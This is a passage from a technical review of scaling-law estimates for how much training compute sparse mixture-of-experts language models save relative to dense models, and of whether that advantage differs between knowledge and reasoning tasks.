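In *Scaling Fine-Grained MoE Beyond 50B Parameters*, Krajewski and two Nvidia researchers later tested part of the law at a much larger scale. They trained sparse models with 56 billion total parameters on 300 billion tokens. The largest run used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, well over a thousand times as much as any run in the original study. Raising G from 1 to 8 lowered the loss from 1.811 to 1.779 in models with 10.7 billion active parameters, and from 1.780 to 1.757 in models with 17.1 billion. Average accuracy on 11 benchmarks rose by 1.7 points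 in both cases.

The smaller model with fine experts therefore matched the larger one with full-sized experts while using 37% fewer active parameters, so fine experts help at scale. The original law would have predicted a loss reduction of about 0.09, roughly three times what the team saw. However, these models had only 8 times the feed-forward parameters of a dense model, while the law assumes 64. The researchers trained no dense model, so their results can't confirm a multiplier of 20 or 40.

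### The efficiency-leverage law

Tian and colleagues took more care to train each kind of model well before comparing them. They first searched for the best learning rate and batch size at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the larger budgets, sparse models did best with bigger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense ones. The team's explanation is that each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch, so it needs a bigger batch for a stable update. They then estimated how best to divide the training budget between model size and amount of text for each kind. Finally, they varied one feature of the sparse design at a time, training over 300 models with up to 28 billion total parameters.

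The activation ratio, the fraction of experts active for each token, mattered most. The team fixed the number of active experts and increased the total from 2 to 256, so the FLOP per token hardly changed. At every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the sparsest model had the lowest loss.

Tian and colleagues found that loss fell as experts got smaller, reached its minimum at a granularity of about 12, and then rose. This seems compatible with Krajewski and colleagues' finding that finer was better, because their main grid stopped at 16 on a scale where Tian's 12 is 24. When Tian's team weakened the balancing loss, the best expert size was larger, presumably because a poor router makes worse use of many small experts.

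Other features had little effect in these experiments. Including one expert that every token uses was better than including none, and moving the attention layers' share of compute between 20% and 50% hardly changed the loss. *Optimal Expert-Attention Allocation in Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) disputes the finding about attention, reporting that a poor split between attention and experts systematically raised the loss at a fixed budget. It therefore adds penalty terms to the scaling law.

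The law that Tian and colleagues fitted predicts the multiplier directly, under their name for it, efficiency leverage (EL):

EL = Â^(α + γ(log G)² + β log G), with α = a + d log C

Here A is the activation ratio, G is granularity and C is the compute budget. The symbols α, β and γ are unrelated to those in the previous law. The fitted values are a = 1.23, d = −0.0761, γ = 0.0167 and β = −0.117. Â is an adjusted activation ratio that has the same form as Clark and colleagues' adjustment to the number of experts, and with the fitted constants it equals A + 0.0163. Since Â is less than 1, a more negative exponent means more leverage, so the negative d makes leverage grow with compute.

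Take an activation ratio of 3.1%, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOP. The adjusted ratio is

Â = 0.031 + 0.0163 = 0.0473

With base-2 logarithms for granularity, log G is 3.58, so the granularity terms are

0.0167 × 3.58² − 0.117 × 3.58 ≈ −0.205

With base-10 logarithms for compute, log C is 22, so

α = 1.23 − 0.0761 × 22 ≈ −0.444

The full exponent is −0.649, and 0.0473^(−0.649) is about 7.2. The same calculation gives 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 14.5 at 10²⁵.

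The paper doesn't state the bases of its logarithms, so base 2 for G and base 10 for C are inferred from its results. These bases reproduce the paper's figure of more than 7 at 10²² FLOP and give a best granularity of about 11, close to the 12 that the team observed. Natural logarithms throughout would give a best granularity of 33 and leverage in the thousands.

The next table compares these values with the multipliers calculated from the Warsaw study's printed coefficients. All of them are extrapolations except the Ant Group value at 10²⁰ FLOP, which is within the range of the Ant Group runs.

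| Training compute (FLOP) | Krajewski and colleagues, full fit | Krajewski and colleagues, best 20% of runs removed | Tian and colleagues, 3.1% active, granularity 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 21 | 18 | 4.6 |
| 10²² | 25 | 19 | 7.2 |
| 10²⁵ | 32 | 20 | 14.5 |

The Ant Group estimate starts much lower and grows much faster, by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute. Differences in the experiments help explain the gap in level, including sparser models and a single learning rate in Warsaw.

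The evidence for fast growth comes from runs with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, with the longest listed run reaching 6 × 10²⁰. The team estimated the leverage values in the fit rather than measuring them directly. For each design, they fitted a curve in which loss is proportional to a power of compute, then used the dense curve to find how much compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss. A sparse model trained with 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and a leverage of 5 corresponds to a dense model at 1.5 × 10²¹, which is beyond the dense runs used to fit the curve. The team held back every point with a leverage above 6, and the law predicted those points well, but they came from the same fitted curves.

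The curves also omit the floor, the constant c in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. The multiplier is therefore one pure power of compute divided by another, so it must rise or fall steadily for ever. The data can determine its direction and speed but cannot show it levelling off. The pilot model described below has about 20 times as many total parameters as active ones. For a design like that, the multiplier would pass 20 at a few times 10²⁶ FLOP, and the law would then predict that the sparse model beats a dense one with all the same parameters active. The growth must slow before that if the Warsaw team's assumption about fully active models is right.

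The unit of compute is also uncertain. Tian and colleagues count only the forward pass in their main text, but in an appendix they count training as three times that, and the sizes and budgets in their list of runs fit the appendix better. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026), which follows the same method, also defines compute per token as training operations. The ambiguity makes little difference to the result, since tripling the budget in the worked example raises the leverage only from 7.2 to 8.1.

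### A direct test with one trillion tokens

Tian and colleagues tested their prediction by training two models on the same trillion tokens. Ling-mini-beta is sparse, with 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active, and the other model is dense, with 6.1 billion parameters. Each of Ling-mini-beta's sparse layers has 384 small experts, 12 of which run on each token, along with one that always runs. By the usual rule, training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP for the sparse model and 3.7 × 10²² for the dense one. The dense model used a little over 7 times as much compute, so the multiplier is about 7 if the two are equally good.

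One team's comparison is better evidence than either scaling law. The team trained a sparse and a dense model on the same data, with a learning rate and batch size chosen for each, and used a far larger training budget than the scaling laws were fitted on. The dense model learned faster at first, but the sparse one slowly caught up. Over the last 100 billion tokens, their losses were within about 0.01 of each other.

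The paper is inconsistent about which model finished ahead. The abstract says the sparse model matched the dense one, the introduction reports a lower final loss for the sparse model, and the section on training says the sparse model nearly matched the dense one. Either way, the difference is small. On a loss of about 2, a gap of 0.01 is half a percent, equivalent to roughly 10% of compute by Kaplan and colleagues' exponent. The multiplier for loss would then be between 6 and 8.

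The benchmark scores are also close on average, at 45.5 for the sparse model and 44.0 for the dense one. The sparse model was ahead on 25 of the 34 tests, but the spread is wide:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Dense, 6.1B | Ling-mini-beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 34 | – | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| HumanEval-Plus | writing code that passes strict tests | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| OpenBookQA | elementary science | 68.6 | 75.2 |
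| MMLU | academic knowledge | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday reasoning | 63.6 | 60.6 |
| BBH | hard, varied reasoning tasks | 48.0 | 35.7 |

Without HumanEval-Plus, the sparse model's average lead shrinks from 1.5 points to 1.1. On BBH, the sparse model scored 12 points below a dense model trained with seven times as much compute, so its compute multiplier on that benchmark was well below 7. The team trained only one model of each kind, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation between benchmarks is noise.

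Both models were also trained on a trillion tokens, far more than is compute-optimal, which affects how to interpret the figure of 7. By the team's allocation laws, a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters should train on about 130 billion tokens, and a sparse one with 0.85 billion active parameters on about 60 billion, though the second number is rough because the sparse law comes from a design with a higher activation ratio. The dense model was therefore trained on about 8 times its optimum and the sparse one on about 17 times.

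Tian and colleagues define leverage by comparing the best dense model and the best sparse model for their respective budgets, but both models in the test pair would have used their compute better if they had been larger and trained on less text. The sparse model was further from its optimum, so it probably wasted more. By a rough estimate using the Warsaw team's coefficients, which describe a different sparse design, the dense model could have reached the same loss with about 5% less compute and the sparse one with about 40% less. That would raise the leverage from 7 to roughly 11 for compute-optimal models.

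The multiplier could still be lower than 7 with less training. The dense model was ahead early on, so if the team had trained the same two models on much less text, the dense model would have won by more than it did at the end, and the multiplier for that pair would have been below 7. A figure of about 7 applies best to developers who deliberately train fairly small models on a great deal of text. The team imitated this practice by giving its experimental models more than three times the optimal number of tokens.

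### Evidence from the other Ling models

A few months earlier, the Ling team had reported a much smaller advantage. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), they trained dense and sparse models with 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP and fitted one curve for each kind to the best loss at each budget. The multiplier was about 3 on average. Extending the curves gave a multiplier of about 3 at 10²¹ FLOP and just over 3.5 at 10²⁴.

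The jump from 3 to 7 mostly reflects a better sparse design. The team's preliminary experiments used a model with 4 of 64 experts active, one more that always runs, and a granularity of 2. The later law gives that design a multiplier of 3.0 at 10²¹ FLOP. At the same budget, it gives nearly double, 5.7, for a design with 3.1% activation and a granularity of 12.

The two analyses give different growth rates, however. For the design with 4 of 64 experts, the later law predicts that the multiplier rises from 3.0 at 10²¹ FLOP to 5.2 at 10²⁴, while the earlier curves reach only a little over 3.5. These correspond to growth of about 20% and 5%, respectively, for each tenfold increase in compute. The same group produced both estimates with similar budgets and much the same methods, so small experiments evidently don't determine this rate very well.

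Theory gives some reason to expect slow growth. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* derives the same exponents for sparse and dense models when size is measured in active parameters. Choosing among experts adds a term that grows only with the logarithm of their number. If this is right, the multiplier should settle at a roughly constant value for a given design. This fits the Warsaw data, where the dense and sparse exponents were almost equal, better than it fits the steep rise in the Ant Group law.

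Ant Group then used the law to design much larger models. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes three sparse models, each of which activates 8 of 256 experts plus one expert that always runs. The largest, Ling-1T, has a trillion total parameters and 51 billion active. The team pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, which implies about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 10,000 times the compute of the largest run used to derive the law.

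The team says these models verify the sevenfold leverage because the two smaller ones perform about as well as dense models with over seven times their active parameters. It compares Ling-mini-2.0, which has 1.4 billion active parameters, with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and Ling-flash-2.0, which has 6.1 billion, with ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B. The rounded sizes give ratios closer to 6, and the team reaches seven by leaving out the embedding tables.

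Comparing the sparse Ling-mini-2.0 with the dense Qwen3-8B is a weak test of a compute multiplier because it compares active parameters, and the ratio of training compute could be quite different if the developers used different amounts of text. The models were also trained on different data, which can matter more than architecture. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Ling-mini-2.0 scored 2% when the team left worked reasoning examples out of the last stage of pretraining and 44% when it included them, while Qwen3-8B scored 14%. With those examples, Ling-mini-2.0 was ahead on most of the mathematics and coding tests but behind on general knowledge, with 74 against 79 on MMLU, and well behind on multilingual tests.

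For Ling-1T, the law predicts a multiplier of about 13. Testing this prediction would require training a dense model with roughly 650 billion parameters on the same 20 trillion tokens. The team compared Ling-1T with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi-K2, both also sparse.

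## The case that the advantage depends on which ability is measured

Because pretraining loss is an average, two models can have the same loss and be good at different things. Three research groups have found signs of this. In their comparisons of more and less sparse models, sparsity helped most on tasks that draw on stored facts and least on tasks that require reasoning, such as mathematics. If they are right, a multiplier of 7 or 20 for loss doesn't apply to every ability, so no single number can convert a sparse model's training compute into its dense equivalent. The Ling-mini-beta test fits this pattern, since the sparse model matched the dense one on average but was 12 points behind on BBH.

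Doing worse at equal loss is different from doing worse at equal training compute, however. A sparse model needs less compute to reach a given loss, so it can do somewhat worse than a dense model with the same loss and still be the better buy:

multiplier on a task = multiplier on loss × transfer factor

The transfer factor is 1 when sparse and dense models with the same loss get the same task score, below 1 when the sparse models score lower, and above 1 when they score higher. Suppose a sparse model reaches some loss with a seventh of the compute that a dense model needs, but on a mathematics test it only matches a dense model trained with half the compute of the first dense model. The transfer factor is 0.5, and the sparse model's compute multiplier on the test is 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. In this example, dense models would score higher on the test for the same compute only if the transfer factor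 fell below 1/7.

### Loss and few-shot scores

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, varied model size, sparsity and training budget. They defined sparsity as the share of experts that stay idle on a token, and tried seven levels from 0 to 98% at budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. For each budget they fitted a smooth surface giving loss as a function of total parameters and sparsity, then found the best model size at each sparsity level. Loss fell steadily as sparsity rose. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, so they could train on more text with the same compute.

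Added sparsity lowered loss by about the same amount at every compute budget, which counts against the claim that the benefit fades with scale. A constant gap in loss would imply a slowly rising compute multiplier, because each doubling of compute lowers a dense model's loss by less than the one before. But the budgets span only a factor of about 33, and the fit is unreliable at the sparse end. The team's formula explained 99% of the variation in the data used to fit it, but only 68% among the held-out 98%-sparse models.

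The models were given standard tests with a few solved examples in each prompt. On language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, loss predicted the error rate well regardless of sparsity, so the transfer factor was close to 1. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and CoQA, sparser models made more errors than denser ones with the same loss. These tests ask questions about a supplied passage, so stored facts are of little use.

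The effect was small. In the appendix, Abnar and colleagues call it a slight advantage for denser models, and in the caption to the detailed plots they conclude that sparsity does not change the relationship between loss and task performance. They suggest that sparser models do worse because they use less compute on each token when answering, and that the gap might shrink at larger training budgets, where the best models have more active parameters.

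### Memorising a phone book and finding a path

Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, give a theoretical reason to expect a difference between tasks. They consider a single-block transformer that must decide whether a graph (a set of points, some pairs of which are joined by edges) contains a two-step path from a given start to a given end. Such a path exists if some point is joined to both.

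The model receives the edges as tokens. Its attention layer has to gather everything relevant into the last token's vector before the feed-forward layer (in a sparse model, the router and one expert) can process it. If that vector is too short, the model loses information about the edges that no later computation can recover. Jelassi and colleagues proved that the vector's width must grow with the size of the graph. This holds for any number of experts, because their proof puts no limit on the computation after attention. They also proved that a dense transformer can solve the problem if its width equals the number of points.

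They then compared models with equal total parameters. At width m, a dense model has on the order of m² parameters and a sparse model with K experts has on the order of Km². With equal totals, the sparse model is therefore narrower by a factor of √K, so with 64 experts it is an eighth as wide. With enough experts, it is too narrow to solve a problem that the dense model can solve.

Comparing models with the same total parameters is a poor way to predict capability from compute, since the dense model uses about K times as much compute per token. Sparse and dense models of the same width use about the same compute per token, and the lower bound on width applies equally to both. Jelassi and Malach (2024) write in a plain-language account, also called *Mixture of Parrots*, that at equal active parameters the sparse model takes more memory and gains nothing. The theorem therefore suggests a multiplier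 of about 1 on this task, meaning that sparsity neither helps nor hurts. It also covers only one block, whereas a model with dozens of layers, or one that writes out intermediate steps, can pass information along in stages.

For memorisation, theory favours sparse models heavily. Suppose a model must learn an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of n random sequences. There are 2ⁿ ways to assign the labels, and a model with W parameters of c bits each can represent at most 2^(cW) functions, so it needs on the order of n parameters. A dense model has to activate all of them. In a sparse model, the router can send about n/K sequences to each expert, and each expert memorises only its share. Ignoring logarithmic factors,

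active parameters ≈ n/K + K·m

where the first term is the size of one expert and the second is the router, which has m weights per expert. The sum is smallest when K = √(n/m). For a million sequences and a width of 100, that gives 100 experts and about 20,000 active parameters, against about a million for a dense model.

Small experiments matched both halves of the theory. The team trained models on invented phone books, with five-letter names and eight-digit numbers, and measured capacity as the largest book for which a model gave at least 90% of the numbers correctly. Capacity tracked total parameters, and a sparse model with 42 million active parameters beat a dense one ten times that size. When models had to find shortest paths in graphs of 50 points, accuracy tracked active parameters, and adding experts helped little.

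They then pretrained ordinary language models on about 63 billion tokens each, some on general text and others on mathematics. On world-knowledge tests such as TriviaQA, scores depended on total parameters, almost regardless of how many were active. On commonsense and mathematics tests, sparse models did worse than dense models with the same number of total parameters.

As with the theorem, the dense models in that comparison had used far more compute. The team's other comparison, between models with equal perplexity (the exponential of loss), is more informative about the multiplier. In it, sparse models did better than dense models on world knowledge and about as well on commonsense and mathematics. The sparse models also used less training compute, because they needed fewer active parameters to reach that perplexity and every model saw the same amount of text. In terms of the formula above,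 the transfer factor was above 1 for knowledge and about 1 for reasoning. Experts therefore did improve reasoning, by roughly as much as their lower loss would predict, which is a milder conclusion than the paper's subtitle, *Experts improve memorization more than reasoning*, might suggest.

Two features of the experiment make its results less certain. The general training text included the benchmarks' training sets, which may favour models that memorise well. In the mathematics collection, the gap between accuracy on training problems and on new problems was also larger for sparse models above 159 million parameters than for dense models, even though each model had seen the training problems only once.

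### When more experts make mathematics worse

In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) report a stronger effect, in which extra experts reduced performance on mathematics. They trained 16-layer models on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematical text. They varied the width from 512 to 2,048, the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256, and the number of experts active on each token (k) from 2 to 16. Expert size was fixed relative to the model's width, so a larger k meant more active parameters.

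Adding experts lowered the loss on ordinary text and the error rates on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its harder variant GSM-Plus, adding experts improved results up to a point and then made them worse, even though the loss on ordinary text was still falling. This happened with both accuracy and task loss, which is the model's error on the tokens of the correct answer. Models with more active parameters had better peak results.

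The added experts stay idle on any given token, so this comparison is at roughly equal training compute. Among the wider models, a less sparse design beat a sparser one on mathematics, but among the small models, the sparser designs were better at everything. Every model in the sweep was a mixture-of-experts model, so the result is about how sparse a model should be and does not give a compute multiplier relative to a dense model.

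The pattern held in models with 32 layers and when the team removed GSM8K's training problems, and the synthetic problems derived from them, from the corpus. A corpus made mostly of Python code gave the same pattern on two programming tests, HumanEval and MBPP. Reinforcement learning raised scores without removing the decline. Among models with the same training loss, those trained at a lower learning rate did better on reasoning. The team used a single peak rate for the whole architecture sweep, so some of the apparent effect of sparsity could be an effect of tuning.

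The three groups disagree about what happens at equal pretraining loss:

| Sparser models compared with denser ones at equal loss | Stored knowledge | Commonsense | Other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnar and colleagues | Same | Same | Slightly worse on reading comprehension |
| Jelassi and colleagues | Better | Same | Same on mathematics |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Same | Same | Worse on mathematics |

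Sparse models did not transfer better to reasoning than to knowledge in any of the three studies, so the direction of the effect looks fairly solid. Its size is unclear, and the categories are not defined consistently. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a memorisation task, while Jelassi and colleagues classify it as a reasoning task.

### Active FLOP and tokens per parameter

Nakamura and colleagues explain their results partly by active FLOP, the compute a model spends on each token in training and in use. Among models with the same training loss, those that activated more experts per token (a larger k) did better on mathematics. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) also question whether activating as few experts as possible is enough, using tests of symbolic reasoning and of combining skills. According to Nakamura and colleagues, that work found that a larger k can help models combine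 familiar skills in new ways.

The other quantity is the number of training tokens per total parameter. Accuracy on mathematics peaked at a ratio of about 20, while trivia and HellaSwag scores kept improving as the ratio fell. The proposed explanation is that spreading a fixed amount of text over more experts leaves each one too little to learn a procedure from. Recalling facts depends more on storage space, so it benefits from the extra parameters anyway. At the same ratio, models with a larger k did better on mathematics.

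The ratio also explains why the reversal appeared only in the larger models. With 125 billion tokens, a model has 20 tokens per parameter when it has about 6 billion total parameters. The next table gives the approximate ratio for models of the shapes the team describes.

| Width | 16 experts | 64 experts | 256 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 250 | 70 | 19 |
| 1,024 | 70 | 19 | 5 |
| 2,048 | 18 | 5 | 1 |

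A model of width 512 can have 256 experts before it drops below 20 tokens per parameter, but a model of width 2,048 reaches that limit with 16. So at least part of the apparent shift towards denser models at higher compute comes from the fixed corpus. Clark and colleagues' experiment had the same limitation. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a larger corpus could move the optimum towards sparser models, even for reasoning. Ant Group's Ling-1T was trained on 20 tokens for each of its parameters, although it activates only about 5% of them on each token.

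A model can also have few active parameters without being short of training text. Ling-mini-beta had about 57 training tokens per total parameter, so a shortage of text can't easily explain its low BBH score, but its small number of active parameters might.

The team did try one longer run, but it doesn't settle the matter. They trained a model of width 2,048, with 2 of 16 experts active, on a trillion tokens and compared it with the same design trained on 125 billion:

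| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Mathematics improved much less than trivia. The team attributes this to a shortage of good mathematical text, and the composition of the data supports that explanation. Mathematics made up about a quarter of the short run's corpus and about 7% of the long run's, so eight times as much text contained only about twice as much mathematics. The experiment also used a single level of sparsity. Repeating the sweep with more mathematical text would show whether the best number of experts rises with corpus size, as the explanation predicts.

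If the figure of 20 holds for larger models, the supply of good text limits how sparse developers can make models without harming reasoning. Repeating text only partly gets round this limit, because repetition harms sparse models more. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared sparse and dense models with equal active parameters, trained on the same total number of tokens but with different amounts of repetition. The smallest dense models were almost unharmed by 8 repetitions, while sparse models began to get worse at 4 and fell behind dense models at 32. The damage grew with total parameters, not active ones, and routers' choices settled early in training, which suggests that each expert then trains repeatedly on much the same small subset of the text. Strong regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, kept sparse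 models ahead even beyond 64 repetitions, though it didn't match training on fresh text.

Repetition may also have affected Nakamura and colleagues' programming results, since they trained on their Python text four times. It is unlikely to explain the whole reversal in programming, because Jha and colleagues found that sparse models still had lower loss than dense ones at 16 repetitions, and the mathematics results came from a corpus that was not deliberately repeated in this way.

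### Does more thinking time close the gap?

If sparse models reason less well because they use less compute per token, they might compensate by generating more tokens, but the evidence on this conflicts.

Abnar and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. They used models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family: dense ones with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and a sparse one with about 2.7 billion active parameters. They had another model rewrite worked GSM8K solutions at lengths from 5 to 100 words and put ten of them in each prompt, which led the models to write shorter or longer answers. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with answer length, from 20% to 70% for the 14-billion-parameter model but only from 1% to 5% for the smallest. The sparse model gained more accuracy per extra word than the trend among the dense models would suggest for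 a dense model with the same number of active parameters.

That is weak evidence that sparsity itself makes longer reasoning more useful. More capable dense models also gained more per word, and a sparse model is usually more capable than a dense one with the same active parameters, so the sparse model's steeper line may only reflect its greater capability. The test included just one sparse model, which the Apple team had not trained.

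Nakamura and colleagues also tried using extra compute to have each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times independently, then taking the most common answer. This raised scores for all models, but those with too many experts still did worse than those with fewer. As the number of samples increased, this drop in performance shrank for models with 8 active experts and grew for those with 2. Activating more experts at test time than in training didn't help in the end either.

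These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the methods do different things. A longer chain of reasoning lets a model break a problem into steps and build on its own intermediate results. Voting can only select an answer that the model already gives often. Taking more samples makes the model's most common answer more likely to win the vote, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong. Voting will therefore tend to widen differences between good and bad models, which may be why the decline grew for the models with 2 active experts.

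Neither group compared models at equal compute per answer. Abnar and colleagues measured accuracy per word, and Nakamura and colleagues gave every model the same number of samples. A sparse model with a seventh of the active parameters could write about seven times as many tokens with the same FLOP. If long reasoning is as useful as the Qwen test suggests, the extra tokens could easily outweigh a modest disadvantage per token.

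### Evidence that sparse models can win on reasoning

Li, Lo and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct counter-evidence in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They trained sparse models with about 7 billion total parameters, between 9% and 53% of them active on each token, and a dense model of the same total size. The dense model got about 1.9 times as much training compute.

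With 20% of its parameters active, the sparse model still beat the dense one in every category of task, including reasoning, both before and after fine-tuning. The multiplier for reasoning was therefore above 1.9 in this comparison. The margins were small on individual tests. After fine-tuning, the sparse model scored 15.5% against 13.3% on GSM8K and 60.0% against 58.0% on BBH, but it was slightly behind on HumanEval, with 21.3% against 22.6%. At such low accuracy, a two-point lead on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 problems is only modest evidence. The sparse model was also trained on more than twice as much text, which is how sparse models normally use the compute they save per token.

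Before fine-tuning, sparser models, with less than 20% of their parameters active, lost to the dense model in every category. The dense model had 1.9 times the compute, so this result means their multiplier was below 1.9, but not necessarily below 1. The active-FLOP explanation also predicts this result. Here a sparser model had the same total parameters and more training text, so it wasn't short of tokens per parameter, but it used less compute on each token.

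Li and colleagues found a best activation ratio of 20%, while Tian and colleagues found that the sparsest designs did best. The results differ because Li and colleagues capped the total number of parameters, since memory limits deployment. Making a model sparser under a cap shrinks its active part, but without a cap a developer can add idle experts and keep the active part the same size. Abnar and colleagues also found that sparsity has an optimum once total size is fixed, and that dense models were best at most budgets when the total was below about 500 million parameters. They reported that the best sparsity rises with model size, whereas Li and colleagues found the same 20% at 2 and 7 billion parameters and attributed the disagreement to undertrained models in Abnar and colleagues' experiments.

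### The sparse reasoning models at the frontier

Most of the experiments above used small models, with at most a few billion active parameters, whereas many of the best-known reasoning models are much larger and sparse. Rio Yokota, the senior member of Nakamura's team, lists Qwen3-235B, gpt-oss-120B, Kimi-K2, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 as very sparse models in a talk abstract (Yokota, *Memorization vs Reasoning in MoEs and Estimating Memory Consumption in Distributed Training*). Nakamura and colleagues add Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025. Jha and colleagues still described sparse architectures as dominant in September 2026, so the strongest reasoning systems of 2026 are probably mostly sparse too, but for closed models this is inferred from their predecessors.

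The success of these sparse models refutes the strong version of the view, that sparsity limits reasoning to a low level. It is also hard to reconcile with a transfer factor so low that dense models would reason better for the same training compute, because developers who care about reasoning have had a strong incentive to notice.

A developer's choice of a sparse model for reasoning doesn't show that the multiplier for reasoning is as large as the multiplier for loss or for knowledge, because the developer can have other reasons to prefer a sparse model, including cheaper answers. Measuring the multiplier for reasoning would take a dense model trained on the same data with several times the compute. The frontier models also differ from the small ones in the respects that Nakamura and colleagues consider important. Qwen3-235B activates 22 billion parameters per token, about three times as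 many as the largest model in their sweep. In that sweep, models with more active parameters reached a better optimum on mathematics, and Abnar and colleagues expected the penalty on reading comprehension to shrink for the same reason. If both trends continue, the transfer factor for reasoning would be closer to 1 at the frontier than in these experiments.

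## Why estimates of the multiplier disagree

The coefficients published by Krajewski and colleagues give a compute multiplier of about 21 for a sparse model trained with 10²⁰ FLOP. A year later Ludziejewski and colleagues, many of them from the same Warsaw team, published coefficients that give 2.9 for the same amount of compute. The two studies differ in expert size, learning rates and the size of their dense baselines, among other things. For most of these choices, we can work out whether they raised or lowered the estimate, and sometimes by how much.

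### Small gaps in loss, large gaps in compute

Loss falls slowly with compute, so a small error in loss becomes a large error in the multiplier. In Krajewski and colleagues' fit for dense models, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 0.11 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 0.06 at 10²⁴ FLOP. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a loss difference of 0.02, the smallest that Clark and colleagues consider meaningful, corresponds to about 25% more compute.

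If the loss above the floor c falls in proportion to C^(−γ), an error of ΔL in either model's loss changes the multiplier by a factor of roughly

exp(ΔL / (γ × (L − c)))

As training compute grows, the loss L gets closer to its floor c, so the same error in loss corresponds to a larger percentage of compute. The largest error of Ludziejewski and colleagues' scaling law on held-out runs was 0.018. Under their dense coefficients, that corresponds to about 17% of compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 45% at 10²⁴ FLOP.

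Uncertainty about the loss floor also affects the multiplier. The floor was 0.47 in the older Warsaw fit and 1.36 in the newer one, which used different text, and no run had a loss near either value. If a sparse model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP has a loss 0.05 below that of the best dense model, the multiplier is 1.8 under the older fit and 3.0 under the newer one.

### One law for dense and sparse models

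Ludziejewski and colleagues trained over 280 models and fitted a single law to the dense and sparse ones together:

L = m/N^μ + n/D^ν + c

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For a dense model, the formula is the same as Hoffmann and colleagues'. The other four quantities depend on the number of experts: m and n follow power laws in Clark and colleagues' adjusted expert count, and μ and ν change linearly with its logarithm. The experts are all full-sized, and each token goes through only one of them.

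The last two columns below are multipliers calculated from the printed coefficients, with the best split between size and text for each model.

| Experts | Size term | Text term | At 10²⁰ FLOP | At 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 30.4 / N^0.182 | 54.0 / D^0.197 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 21.8 / N^0.168 | 119.9 / D^0.234 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 32 | 16.5 / N^0.156 | 234.7 / D^0.265 | 2.9 | 3.5 |

A multiplier of 2.9 is a compute saving of about 65%. In the team's plot, savings likewise increase with the number of experts and the budget.

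The exponents quantify the opposing effects of model size and training length on the multiplier. Ten times as many active parameters cut the size term by 34% in a dense model but only 30% in a model with 32 experts. Ten times as much text cuts the text term by 36% in the dense model and 46% in the sparse one. When a developer splits additional compute well between model size and text, the two effects nearly cancel, and the multiplier grows by about 9% for each tenfold increase in compute.

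Expert size explains a factor of about 2 in the gap between 21 and 2.9. Krajewski and colleagues' law gives about 11 at 10²⁰ FLOP with full-sized experts instead of ones an eighth as large. The number of experts explains a little more, since extending the joint law from 32 experts to the older study's 64 raises its figure from 2.9 to 3.8.

Even when the two laws describe almost the same design, with about 44 total parameters for each active one, they give multipliers of 11 and 3.8. The conversion from loss to compute can't be the main reason, because the fitted gap in loss between dense and sparse models already differs, at 0.36 in one law and 0.15 in the other. The remaining possible explanations are different training text, different learning rates, and the size of the dense baselines, which had up to 85 million parameters in the older study and 2.7 billion in the newer one. The lower multiplier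 deserves more trust because its dense curve was fitted to much larger models.

### Fixed and free token counts

Training both kinds of model on the same number of tokens lowers the multiplier, because sparse models do best with fewer active parameters and more text. Under the joint law, the best dense model at 10²⁰ FLOP has 1.7 billion parameters and trains on 9.7 billion tokens. A model with 32 experts and the same active size and token count has a multiplier of 2.4, compared with 2.9 when both are optimized for the sparse model. At 10²² FLOP, the reduction is smaller, from 3.5 to 3.3.

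Training sparse and dense models on the same number of tokens does little harm if that number is sensible for the dense model. Enlarging the models without adding training text, as Clark and colleagues did, seriously distorts the estimated multiplier.

Du, Gunter and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting MoE and Dense Speed-Accuracy Comparisons for LLM Training*, object to comparing models at equal token counts for the opposite reason. When a sparse and a dense model have equal active parameters and train for the same number of steps, the sparse one takes longer on real machines, so it gets a larger budget than the FLOP count suggests. Both objections hold, because equal token counts put the sparse model at a disadvantage in a comparison by FLOP but at an advantage in a comparison by time.

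### Tuning the models

A badly tuned dense baseline raises the multiplier. If the dense models in the joint law had losses 0.02 too high at 10²² FLOP, an error of about 1%, the multiplier for 32 experts would be estimated at 4.7 instead of 3.5. The same error in the sparse models' losses would lower it to about 2.6.

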